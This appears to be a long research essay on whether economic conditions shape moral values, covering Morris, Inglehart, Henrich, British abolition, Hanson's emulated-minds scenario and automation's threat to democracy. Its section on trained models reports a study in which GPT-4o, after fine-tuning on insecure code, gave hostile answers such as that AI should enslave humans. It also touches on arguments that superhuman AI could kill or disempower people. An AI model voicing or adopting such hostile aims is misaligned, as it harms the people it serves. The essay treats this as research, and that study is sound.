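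Korsgaard's distinction is compatible with Morris's causal claim, since the economy could explain why people came to oppose slavery even if slavery was always wrong. Her other argument challenges his claim more, because if people sometimes change their values because they can't justify them, then moral reasoning is also a cause. Korsgaard believes moral progress is real, but a trend in values is poor evidence of it. As *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) points out, Western countries had been acquiring colonies for about three centuries by 1750, so someone extrapolating from that trend at the time would have concluded that colonialism was morally right.

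### What would count against the theory?

Morris's slogan that "each age gets the thought it needs" risks being true by definition. If we can tell what an age needed only by looking at what people believed, no belief could contradict the slogan. Morris answers that energy capture never made anyone adopt hierarchy, but that societies that moved towards it did better wherever it helped them support large populations and organise efficiently. Researchers can test whether those societies did better if they measure success separately from values.

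| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The economy limits values | A society keeps values for many generations that its economy should have made unaffordable |
| The economy selects among values | Societies with unsuitable values do as well as their neighbours and feel no pressure to change |
| The economy determines values | Societies with the same kind of economy hold lastingly different values |

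Morris himself offers some tests in *Stop Making Sense* (2022). He predicts that farming societies should generally be more unequal than foraging ones, that agrarian empires should be more unequal than small farming groups, and that larger cities should be more hierarchical than smaller ones. Archaeologists can check all of these predictions, but they are about institutions rather than values, and people living under a king may have praised him only because it was dangerous not to.

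Morris also rarely compares energy with other possible causes, as Hanson complains in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*. When Wiblin suggested that fossil fuels changed values by giving people the time to think about ethics and the money to act on their conclusions, Morris called this the same theory with a different mechanism, and said nobody could yet tell which mechanism was right. But the mechanisms lead to different forecasts. People who reasoned their way to equality might keep valuing it after it stopped being an advantage, whereas competition would work against those who did.

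The timing in Morris's account is also flexible. He says energy capture in Britain, France, Spain and the Netherlands was already rising by 1600 because of Atlantic trade. This helps him explain why some liberal ideas came before steam power, but it also means that "fossil-fuel values" could begin well before fossil fuels mattered much.

### Societies that don't fit the stages

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the idea that societies pass through fixed stages. They argue that people have always been able to move away, disobey and reorganise their societies. Morris accepts most of their facts but disputes the conclusions they draw.

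One of their examples is the Cheyenne of the North American plains, who lived in small bands without chiefs for most of the year. Each autumn they gathered to hunt bison and appointed leaders with a police force, which could whip rule-breakers, destroy their property and even kill them. Morris replies that this authority lasted only as long as the hunt required it. The Shoshone, further west, likewise gave "rabbit bosses" power over communal hunts and ignored them afterwards. If Morris is right, the economy shaped organisation from one season to the next. But the same people evidently accepted both equality and strict command, so we can't infer a single set of political values from the fact that they were foragers.

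Some early cities are harder for Morris to explain. Archaeologists have found few signs of entrenched inequality in the cities of the Indus Valley, at Teotihuacan in Mexico or at several huge settlements in Ukraine. Morris says nobody knows why, but that the vast majority of ancient cities had rich and powerful rulers. Graeber and Wengrow also point to Cahokia, a city near present-day St Louis. They think its people left to escape violent rulers in the fourteenth century. Morris suspects that if Europeans had not arrived, a new state would eventually have formed there, as usually happens after a collapse.

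The slow pace of change is an even bigger problem for the claim that the economy determines values. Domesticated plants took about 3,000 years, from 9500 to 6500 BCE, to rise from under 20% to over 80% of plant remains at Near Eastern sites. The region shows little sign of institutionalised inequality before about 5500 BCE. If farming caused hierarchy there, the effect took roughly 4,000 years to appear.

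Morris's best evidence comes from estimates of inequality at many ancient sites. Inequality rose after farming began, and rose fastest once land became scarcer than labour. It also rose further in Europe and Asia than in the Americas, which had no large draught animals to help a family work more land. Graeber and Wengrow's emphasis on political choice does not easily explain this pattern.

### Ploughs and hoes

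Comparing farming societies with one another is a cleaner test, because they differ in fewer other ways. Morris says that African farmers with plenty of land and few people often dug with hoes, and that women did nearly as much of the fieldwork as men. Ploughing needs more upper-body strength, so if the economy shapes values, plough farmers should have had less equal attitudes to women than hoe farmers.

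*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found that people whose ancestors used ploughs are now less supportive of equality for women, and that fewer of the women work outside the home. Attitudes might have influenced which tool people chose, so the paper also compared places where soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing with places where they didn't suit them. The pattern remained, and it also appeared among the children of immigrants, who had grown up in the same country but whose ancestors had farmed differently.

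A commenter on a LessWrong review of Morris's book argues that if differences between kinds of farming had such large effects, the bigger differences between farming, foraging and industry probably did too. This is reasonable, but most of the people compared have never used a plough, so the same evidence shows that values can long outlive the economy that encouraged them.

### What surveys have found since 1981

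The World Values Survey and its European counterpart ask representative samples of people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and sex. In *Value Change and the Persistence of Cultural Traditions*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) analysed four rounds of these surveys, which ran from 1981 to 2001 and covered 81 societies with more than 85% of the world's population.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart had earlier looked for groups of survey answers that rise and fall together across countries. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries on more than twenty measures of basic values. Both dimensions appeared again when later surveys added 23 countries.

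The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies put more weight on religion, on the ties between parents and children, and on deference to authority. The second dimension runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, trust and political participation. Inglehart and Welzel expected industrialisation to move societies along the first dimension, and the later shift from factories to services and knowledge work to move them along the second. They split what Morris treats as one fossil-fuel era into two stages with different effects.

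In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel call changes in values "roughly predictable" from economic development. But in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker found, using data from 65 societies, that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still affected a country's values after it had modernised. Members of different religions in the same country differed much less in their values than people in different countries did. Inglehart and Baker concluded that religious traditions had become part of national cultures, which schools and the media pass on to everyone.

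These surveys are far better evidence about values than anything that survives from ancient societies, because they record what ordinary people say they believe. But they started long after most richer countries had industrialised. They also can't easily show whether wealth changed values, values helped create wealth, or something else caused both.

More recent data make a simple link with income less likely. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) reports on a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues, who compared 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, but worldwide, values moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

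Income per person grew by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, yet acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. People also came to place less importance on teaching children to work hard in Canada, but more in Hong Kong. If income determined values, we would expect similar growth to produce similar changes.

### Did Church marriage rules come first?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks an important part of the change began with religion, more than a thousand years before industrialization. In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), he argues that the Western Church gradually broke up Europe's clans by changing whom people could marry. From about the fourth century, it restricted marriage between relatives and opposed customs such as taking several wives or marrying a dead brother's widow. The ban on marrying relatives was widest in the eleventh century,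 when it extended to sixth cousins.

Someone in a village full of relatives therefore had to look for a spouse elsewhere. Over generations, clans lost control over land and marriage, and people came to rely more on strangers in towns, guilds, monasteries and universities. Henrich argues that this made Europeans more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less willing to conform, and that these habits later helped markets and science grow. On this account, changes in values helped cause economic change, as well as the other way round.

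Henrich, Jonathan Schulz and two colleagues tested part of this account in *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019). They found that populations that had spent longer under the Western Church were more individualistic and trusting. This held across countries and across regions within Europe, so national wealth or government is a less likely explanation. But the Church did not spread at random, and places it controlled early may have differed in other ways, such as having been under Roman rule.

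The Church may have had economic motives too. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued that its rules left more families without heirs, so that more property went to the Church. Henrich thinks that clans originally became strong because they helped farmers defend land, so his account allows for economic selection. However, medieval Europe and China both lived by farming, so the energy source alone doesn't explain why clans weakened in Europe but remained important in China.

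### Was the end of slavery an accident?

Slavery is a good test case because nearly every large farming society accepted it, and every country now outlaws it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies. Morris attributes the change to the rise of factory wages. The historian Eric Williams had given a different economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations declined.

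The timing doesn't fit either explanation well. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher showed that the slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Abolition was also expensive. The government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the trade cost the country nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

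At first, industry made slavery more profitable in some places. British mills needed cotton, and enslaved people in the American South grew most of it. The US census count of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

Christopher Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British antislavery campaign could easily never have happened. Many people had already disliked slavery but done little about it. Brown thinks the American Revolution made the difference. Losing the colonies led Britons to worry about their country's moral reputation, and opposing the slave trade became a way to restore it. A small network of Quakers and evangelical Anglicans then turned this concern into a mass movement.

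In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that widespread legal slavery could plausibly have survived into the modern world. The Netherlands supports his case. It was rich and commercial but had no comparable popular movement, and it kept slavery in its American colonies until 1863.

But even if a campaign in one country was accidental, abolition worldwide may not have been. Vermont banned adult slavery in 1777, and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, before Britain had a mass movement. After a huge slave revolt in what is now Haiti, revolutionary France abolished slavery in 1794, although Napoleon later restored it. The last places in the Americas to give up slavery, including the southern United States, Cuba and Brazil, were mostly those whose exports depended on it. This is what we'd expect if the economy affected how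 hard it was to abolish slavery.

Even if the economic case is right, it would not make abolition inevitable. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had industrial economies and still forced millions of people to work. Ranalli doubts that economics ever fully explained slavery, even on farms. He argues that a landowner should want fewer workers if an extra one adds little to the harvest, so he sees slavery mainly as a way for some people to hold power over others. Brown has strong evidence that Britain's abolition campaign depended on particular events. MacAskill's claim that slavery might have lasted until now without them is much more speculative, because we have only one history to study.

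### Limits, selection or determination?

The evidence is consistent with the claim that the economy limits values, but the limits are wide enough to have allowed both Athens and Sparta, and both kings and cities with no visible rulers. The cases of Hong Kong and Canada, medieval Europe and China, and Britain and the Netherlands are enough to reject the stronger claim that the economy determines values. *Respect for Persons and the Evolution of Morality* describes moral codes as partly a matter of chance, because each depends on where a society started and on the unexpected events it met.

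The evidence supports a weaker form of selection than Morris's slogan suggests. The findings on ploughs and ancient inequality are hard to explain without selection. But *Further thoughts on hierarchy and inequality* doubts that competition between groups is strong enough to give a community the best possible set of norms. Competition can also select only among values that someone already holds. Ranalli notes that Morris doesn't explain where new values come from, and suggests that the urges to dominate and to resist domination recur in every era.

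If selection is real but slow and imprecise, we might be able to predict from how a future economy worked which values would put the people who held them at a disadvantage. That knowledge wouldn't be enough to predict which of the other values people would choose, or how many generations they could keep the disadvantageous ones.

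## What would a society of emulated or artificial minds value?

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the most detailed attempt to work out a future society's values from its economy. Hanson imagines a world run by ems, which are hypothetical computer models of particular human brains. He takes cheap emulation as given, assumes strong competition and little regulation, and derives wages, cities, law and family life from standard results in economics and other fields. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says he is describing a likely scenario, not advocating it.

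In this scenario, all humans have to retire, but as a group they are rich and quickly get richer. Ems crowd into a few dense cities, work and play mostly in virtual reality, and typically think about 1,000 times as fast as humans. Their economy doubles every few weeks.

### Cheap copies and hard work

The argument starts with wages. Suppose a company has an em who is a good accountant. A second copy costs only as much as its computer, energy and cooling. If accountants earn more than that, someone will make another copy and charge less. Copying continues until wages barely cover the cost of running an em. Hanson thinks almost all wages would be within a factor of four of that cost once companies had scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds.

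Employers would copy whichever minds did the most work for the money. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, roughly one in eight million of those alive today. The typical emulated mind could therefore have very unusual attitudes even if no individual's attitudes had changed. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is happy to work twelve hours a day, and an employer makes a million copies of that person and of nobody else. The share of workers with that attitude rises from 0.1% to 99.9% in one round of hiring.

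Most ems would be "spurs", copies that an em makes for a task lasting perhaps an hour. Afterwards the spur is deleted, or retires to a much slower and cheaper speed. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, so an em who refused to split off spurs would struggle to find work. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. If so, they could value their lives as much as we do and still accept being deleted as spurs.

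### Why farmers' values?

These economic steps lead to hard-working minds that don't object to deletion. Farmer values also include religion, respect for authority and acceptance of rank, and Hanson relies on history to predict those. In his theory, people drifted back towards forager attitudes as they grew rich, because fear and social pressure had less effect on them. Ems would be poor again, so he expects them to return to farmer values.

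Religion helped farmers put up with unnatural ways of living, and Overcoming Bias suggests that religious ems might more easily accept being deleted when a more efficient version of themselves became available. Hanson adds that the most productive people today tend to be married, religious and conscientious, so employers would select for those traits.

| Prediction | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
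| Wages close to the cost of running an em | Economics: copies are cheap and employers compete |
| Most ems are copies of about 1,000 people | Economics: employers copy the best workers |
| The economy doubles in a few weeks | Both: how fast factories can duplicate their own mass, and the size of past speed-ups |
| Communities of about a trillion | History: each era's communities were roughly the square of the previous era's |
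| The era lasts a year or two | History: the economy doubled a similar number of times in each era |
| Values closer to farmers' than to ours | Both: economics predicts poverty, and history links poverty to farmer values |

The prediction about wages doesn't depend on how fast the economy doubles. If shortages of land or energy held growth to 5% a year, wages would still fall to the cost of running an em, as long as employers could make more copies whenever wages rose above that cost.

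The weakest part of the argument is the historical link from poverty to farmer values. In Hanson's account, farmers obeyed because a villager whom the others shunned might starve. Ems would earn very little, but they would feel no hunger, pain or illness, and they could live as long as their civilisation did. In Hanson's revised theory, feeling safe matters more than being rich, so comfortable ems might keep forager attitudes. They would have other fears, such as war or thieves stealing and torturing copies of their minds, but we don't know whether these would have the same effect as the fear of famine.

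The other historical arguments have problems too. A reader of Hanson's post doubted that religious people are any readier to accept death. A link between marriage and productivity among ordinary workers is weak evidence about the most productive person in eight million. If employers can copy people who already love the work, they have less need to use fear or religion to make anyone do it. Selecting such people could therefore produce the behaviour Hanson expects without the rest of the farmer outlook.

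Ems would have time to develop stable customs. To an em who thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, an economy that doubles every month would seem to take 83 years to double, a growth rate of about 0.8% a year. Life would seem to change more slowly than it does now, and an era of one or two calendar years would feel like one or two thousand years.

### Would ems be slaves?

The economist Bryan Caplan agrees that employers would choose which minds to copy, but expects them to choose docile people. Caplan (2016) argues that most people would feel little sympathy for ems, so the law wouldn't protect them. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner can't tell how much the worker can do. With ems, an owner could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see how well they performed, and punish any later copy that did worse. Caplan concludes that most ems would be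 "effectively slaves with little human personality". He considers this a great outcome for humans, because he doesn't think ems would be conscious.

Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers aren't especially productive today. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be murder victims. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that slavery would bring little profit. If an em's work earns hardly more than its computer costs, an owner saves very little by not paying it. This is a good answer if owners only want to avoid paying wages, but threats could still be profitable if they made an em do more work on the same computer.

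Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, points out that a human owner who checked on the workers once a day would leave them alone for about three years of their own time. Ems would therefore have to manage other ems, and the managers would have every reason to believe that ems have feelings.

Caplan and Hanson start from much the same economics, but Hanson expects competition to favour proud, religious high achievers, while Caplan expects it to favour obedient drones. To know which minds it would favour, we'd have to know which personality does best in jobs nobody has ever done.

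### Bostrom's objection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks competition could remove whatever makes lives worth living. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could happen to uploaded minds. In the first, they stay conscious but give up love, humour, games and art, because minds that spend time on these lose out to minds that only work. Bostrom suspects that many such activities evolved partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, showing off would be a waste of time.

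In the second, firms replace the parts of minds one by one with standard modules that do the job better, until there may be nobody left who is conscious. The economy could keep growing and producing impressive technology even with no one to enjoy it.

Hard work would not necessarily make ems miserable, though. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging their happiness by how we would feel in their place. Owners could adjust an em's mood directly, so its happiness would depend on which mood made workers most productive. Nobody knows whether that mood would be joy, mild contentment or anxiety.

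In Hanson's scenario, the main protection against these outcomes is that brains are too complicated to redesign. He assumes engineers could make only a limited set of small adjustments, so ems would keep human feelings and friendships, and most would think it good to be an em. Their approval would be weak evidence that nothing valuable had been lost, since employers would have chosen them partly for liking their lives. The protection is also temporary. If the era feels like a thousand years or more to ems, they would have a very long time to learn how to redesign brains. Hanson doesn't claim to know what would come next.

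Governments might limit copying instead. Bostrom concludes that, in some conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could prevent his scenario, but thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Limits might achieve little if even one country allowed unlimited copying. If that country's economy doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, unless other countries could cut off its supply of computers.

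### How trained models get their values

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. Trained models can now do much of the work of skilled programmers and researchers, but nobody has emulated a human brain.

A language model begins with no attitudes. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. This teaches the model to imitate all sorts of people, from the kind to the cruel. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. Next, human raters or other models compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Companies also write rules. In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles, and learns from the improved versions.

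In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia and colleagues tracked how the values of Llama and Qwen models changed during training. Training on example answers largely set the values that the models expressed, and later training on preferences rarely changed them.

People's values are shaped partly by their genes, which come from ancestors who survived and had children. Children also have their own needs and temperaments, and may reject what their parents teach. Over generations, groups with harmful customs may shrink or copy their neighbours. An em would start with the results of all this because it would be a copy of an adult. A trained model gets only the traces of it that people have left in text, and a company then decides which of those traces to strengthen.

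Those traces come mostly from rich countries. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues gave a language model questions from the World Values Survey. Its answers were closest to those of people in Western, educated, rich societies. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people. Trained models therefore seem to start much closer to modern values than to farmer values.

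### How stable are a model's values?

The values a model expresses can depend on how the question is asked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues gave models a popular political quiz. The models' answers changed with the wording, and also when they could reply freely instead of choosing an option.

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), found more consistency. When models had to choose between many pairs of outcomes, the choices of more capable models fitted a single consistent ranking better. The two findings are compatible, because a model could be consistent within one type of question and still answer another type differently.

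Training can also change a model's values by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. We wouldn't expect a person to change this much after learning to write insecure code. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the values of newer models may be more stable.

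### Which parts of the em argument still apply?

| Step in the argument about ems | Does it apply to trained models? |
|---|---|
| Copies are cheap, so wages fall towards the cost of running them | Yes |
| Competition favours minds that do more work for less money | Yes, but developers can retrain a model instead of looking for a better one |
| Workers have to accept long hours and deletion | Barely, since a model may not mind either, and developers can train it not to |
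| Workers begin with the values of particular people | No, they begin with text, feedback and company rules |
| Poverty brings back fear, and fear brings back farmer values | Probably not, since this depends on how human minds evolved |

The economic steps mostly apply, but the historical step from poverty to farmer values does not. In *AI is Acceleration*, as in his older growth model, Hanson expects that full automation would push human wages down to the cost of running an AI, far below what a person needs to live. He advises people to insure themselves against losing their jobs.

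To forecast an AI's values, then, we should look more at what its developers and customers reward than at the history of farming. The philosopher Maarten Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, in a passage quoted in a comment on a 2025 essay by Hanson. Dogs evolve, but breeders decide which ones reproduce and have mostly chosen friendly ones. Boudry thinks AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

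The comparison with dog breeding is useful but only partly reassuring. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs, and some customers will want ruthless or flattering AI. People also lose some of their control as AI systems do more of the research that produces the next generation.

### Hanson on AI as our descendants

Hanson thinks we should accept that AI will develop its own values. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. He means "descendants" literally, and in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he defines them as future things that resemble you because you caused them, and that tend to produce more of their kind. By this definition, a novel that inspires similar novels has descendants. He considers advanced AI a much more important case because it inherits nearly everything in our culture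 that it can.

According to *AI is Acceleration*, descendants have always changed their values and eventually won most conflicts with ancestors who were still alive, yet ancestors made great sacrifices to help them. Hanson expects the same with AI, and says that preventing this would take unprecedented power over our descendants. But AI companies already have such power over their models. They can retrain a model overnight, or delete it and start again, which no parent could do with a child.

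Readers objected that parents love particular children, or care about humanity, but don't care about "descendants" in this technical sense. We can't work out what we should care about from how a word is defined. Hanson also says that the descendants most worth helping are those who do least harm to other descendants, and an AI that pushed aside our grandchildren would not meet that standard.

In his 2025 essay, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson applies the comparison to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. By his summary, they think we can predict very little about what a powerful mind will want from how it was trained, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream or use contraception. Hanson replies that this argument would apply equally to human descendants whose values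 changed. He thinks we can infer at least something about what a mind will want from its training, and that joy is probably common among minds.

If we could predict nothing about what a mind will want from its training and selection, Hanson's own forecasts about ems would fail too. In a comment on the essay, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave us crude detectors for useful things such as sugar, and new products can set them off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted chess, poetry or monks this way. So we might be able to predict that a trained model will pursue crude substitutes for what its developers wanted, but not which ones.

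Hanson's most confident forecast is much less specific. He says in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances". This is probably true in the long run if competition continues, but many different sets of values could fit it.

### Morris on values after fossil fuels

Morris reached the idea of a future beyond humanity by extrapolating his index of social development, which combines measures such as energy use and the size of the largest city. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the index had risen by about 900 points since the ice age. If recent trends continued, it would reach about 5,000 points in a century, a rise more than four times that of the previous 15,000 years. Morris concluded that "the boundaries of humanity as we know it" will probably end within 100 years.

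Morris says we can't foresee the future by imagining everything in today's world four times larger, just as a forager who imagined a bigger band would not have foreseen kings and ploughs. He adds that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries. According to *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, Morris suggests in his book that a new era could begin by 2082, perhaps with emulations of everyone alive. He expects its values to be very different from ours, but doesn't say what they would be.

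Ranalli considers this future too implausible to take seriously, because it assumes that energy use per person will keep growing exponentially. He also thinks modern values could survive the end of fossil fuels, because a society with other sources of energy could still give people enough security to choose their own goals. Such a society could even become less tolerant of violence and hierarchy.

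Morris's theory doesn't give a clear forecast for ems either, because it doesn't specify whether their values would depend on the energy they capture per calendar day or per day they experience. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day, and Hanson expects efficient ems to need much less at the same speed. By Morris's measure, such an em would capture less energy than a forager, who captured 4,000 to 5,000 kilocalories a day. But an em that ran 1,000 times as fast could use up to 400,000 kilocalories per calendar day, more than any modern person, but still under 400 per day it experienced.

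Morris mentions one modern value that trained AI might undermine, the belief that people should make their own decisions. In his 2022 interview with Wiblin, he says Amazon is already better than he is at picking out books he wants to read. He asks whether it would still be a good idea to let as many people as possible decide for themselves if algorithms made better decisions than voters and politicians.

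## Would automation remove the conditions that favoured democracy?

Powerful people might stop letting everyone else take part in political decisions, whatever the answer to Morris's question. Economists have described the link between industry and democracy more precisely than Morris describes the link between energy and hierarchy, so we can go through it step by step and examine what automation might undo.

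### Why did the rich share power?

Before 1832, fewer than one British adult in ten could vote. The rich men who governed the country expected poorer voters to tax them more heavily, yet within a century Britain had given nearly every adult the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution.

A frightened elite could have promised money instead of the vote. But poor people can rarely organise a serious revolt, so the rich could stop paying once the danger had passed. Giving poor people the vote made the promise believable, because they could then set taxes themselves. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) describe this as turning power based on force, which is usually temporary, into power based on law.

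For example, suppose a poor person earns 50 a year and taxes on the rich could raise this to 70. A revolution would give each poor person 60, because it would seize the wealth of the rich but destroy much of it. Now suppose the rich keep power and pay these taxes only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is one year in ten, poor people average 52, so they would do better to revolt, and the rich have to give them the vote to prevent it. If it is seven years in ten, poor people average 64 and will accept the payments without the vote.

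This means that workers who are always well organised may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, built a welfare state but not a full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper, so its general logic is more reliable than its exact conditions.

Industry gave the rich less reason to resist sharing power. Land is easier to tax than machines or skills, so landowners have more to fear from poor voters than industrialists do. Industrial businesses rely more on cooperation at work and in trade, so unrest does them more damage. Democracy also threatens forced labour, which is less useful in factories than on plantations.

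### Running the argument backwards

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) gives a similar account of industry and adds that early industrial states relied more on mass armies, whose soldiers could demand political rights. He then asks what would happen if machines could do all the work.

| | Farming | Industry | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing wealth | Land is easy to divide | Factories are hard to divide, and owners can invest elsewhere | Redistribution disrupts production less, and more people demand it |
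| Educating ordinary people | Little benefit to landowners | Gives employers better workers | No economic benefit to owners |
| Strikes and revolts | Scattered villagers struggle to organise | City crowds can organise, and stoppages are costly | Strikes have no effect, and machines suppress protests |
| Refusing to fight | Less of a threat | A serious threat to states with mass armies | No effect, because machines fight |

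Garfinkel thinks democracy may be flourishing only for a brief period between industrialisation and automation. The argument depends on human labour losing nearly all its value. Essential tasks that are hard to automate could delay or prevent that loss.

His claim about redistribution is the least convincing. An automated factory would still be hard to divide, and its owner could still threaten to invest abroad. The loss of strikes and conscription as threats is harder to dispute. In the example above, if machines could put down every revolt, poor people could never get 60 by force, and the rich would have no reason to offer them anything.

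However, the 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. It can explain why an automated dictatorship would never become a democracy, but not why an existing democracy would fail. *Our Argument* covers that case with a theory of coups, in which the rich overthrow a democracy if redistribution costs them more than a coup would.

Inequality makes the rich more likely to choose repression over democracy, because they would pay a larger share of the taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson think countries with middling inequality are most likely to become democracies. In very equal countries people have little reason to revolt, and in very unequal ones, such as South Africa under apartheid, the rich have too much to lose from democracy to accept it. If automation left most people living on welfare payments, a country could become more like the very unequal ones.

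But existing democracies have defences. Parties and trade unions have a stake in the system, and elected governments usually have more control over the army than citizens of a dictatorship do. If machines replaced soldiers and police, much would depend on whether elected governments controlled those machines.

Democracies might also lose their advantages over rival autocracies. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies last, including a finding that countries become about 20% richer per person after democratising. Dictatorships have often made poor decisions because they couldn't process enough information, as happened in Soviet planning. Von Knebel thinks AI could largely solve this problem. It could also make coups against dictators less likely. But the evidence that democracies are more innovative is mixed, so we don't know how large their advantage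 is.

### Does the theory fit the past?

Britain's reforms fit fairly well with the theory that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. When the prime minister Earl Grey introduced the reform that Parliament passed in 1832, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 reform, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that new ideas were the main cause, because the writings of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe decades before most countries extended the vote.

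But unrest often failed to bring reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that most of the countries it discusses also had large demonstrations with no obvious result. If we count only the protests that came before successful reforms, the theory that unrest brings reform will look stronger than it is.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratisation, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are no more likely to be democracies. This is weak evidence, since a general strike can threaten a government without guns. He puts more weight on war. Most European laws for universal suffrage came around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes. Sweden is a problem for this explanation because it stayed out of the First World War, yet its conservatives conceded full democracy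 in 1918, after an economic crisis and mass protests.

Being useful to the rich has not been enough to win people the vote. Farming societies depended on peasants for thousands of years and seldom let them vote. *Landowners and Democracy* finds that landowners who relied on large amounts of labour often held democracy back, as in Prussia, where they pressed legislators to keep the vote restricted. An elite that needs workers may try to control them instead of bargaining with them. So automation threatens democracy mainly if it removes people's power to refuse, and usefulness alone is a poor measure of that power.

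The theory also explains little about how women, about half of adults, got the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing social values, because the suffragettes did not pose a serious threat of revolution and women's votes had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor. If values could extend democracy without a threat of revolution, they might also help preserve it.

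### Is democracy a fad?

Garfinkel's other reason for doubting that democracy will last doesn't depend on why it spread. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some ancient Greek cities were nearly democracies for about two centuries, but that trend ended. Europe's witch hunts also rose and fell within about two centuries.

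Garfinkel estimated about a 4 in 5 chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years. This assumes that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He later said he hadn't thought the number through rigorously. He doesn't think a less democratic world would have to be a dystopia, because many people under dictatorships today have ordinary lives and rising incomes.

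The number depends heavily on which trends we compare democracy with. If we are equally likely to be at any point in a trend's lifetime, a trend that has lasted 200 years has a 1 in 6 chance of lasting another thousand, which is close to Garfinkel's estimate. But a trend that has lasted 2,000 years, such as the spread of Christianity, has a 2 in 3 chance.

By the same rule, industry would have about a 1 in 5 chance of lasting another thousand years. Few people would accept that figure, because we know why industry spread and what could end it. One reader of Garfinkel's essay similarly argued that we know enough about democracy not to rely on such averages. Another pointed out that many trends could reverse and still be a small share of all trends. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database to check this, but warned that historians may have overlooked short-lived trends, especially in older periods.

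The record of past states is a good reason not to assume that democracy is permanent. It is much weaker evidence on whether automation would end democracy, since none of those states had automated its workforce. Garfinkel himself accepts that the economic theory leaves out important cultural causes.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from elections to the whole of society. It claims that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can work without human labour and thought. If AI replaced that labour and thought, people could lose control of them even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted.

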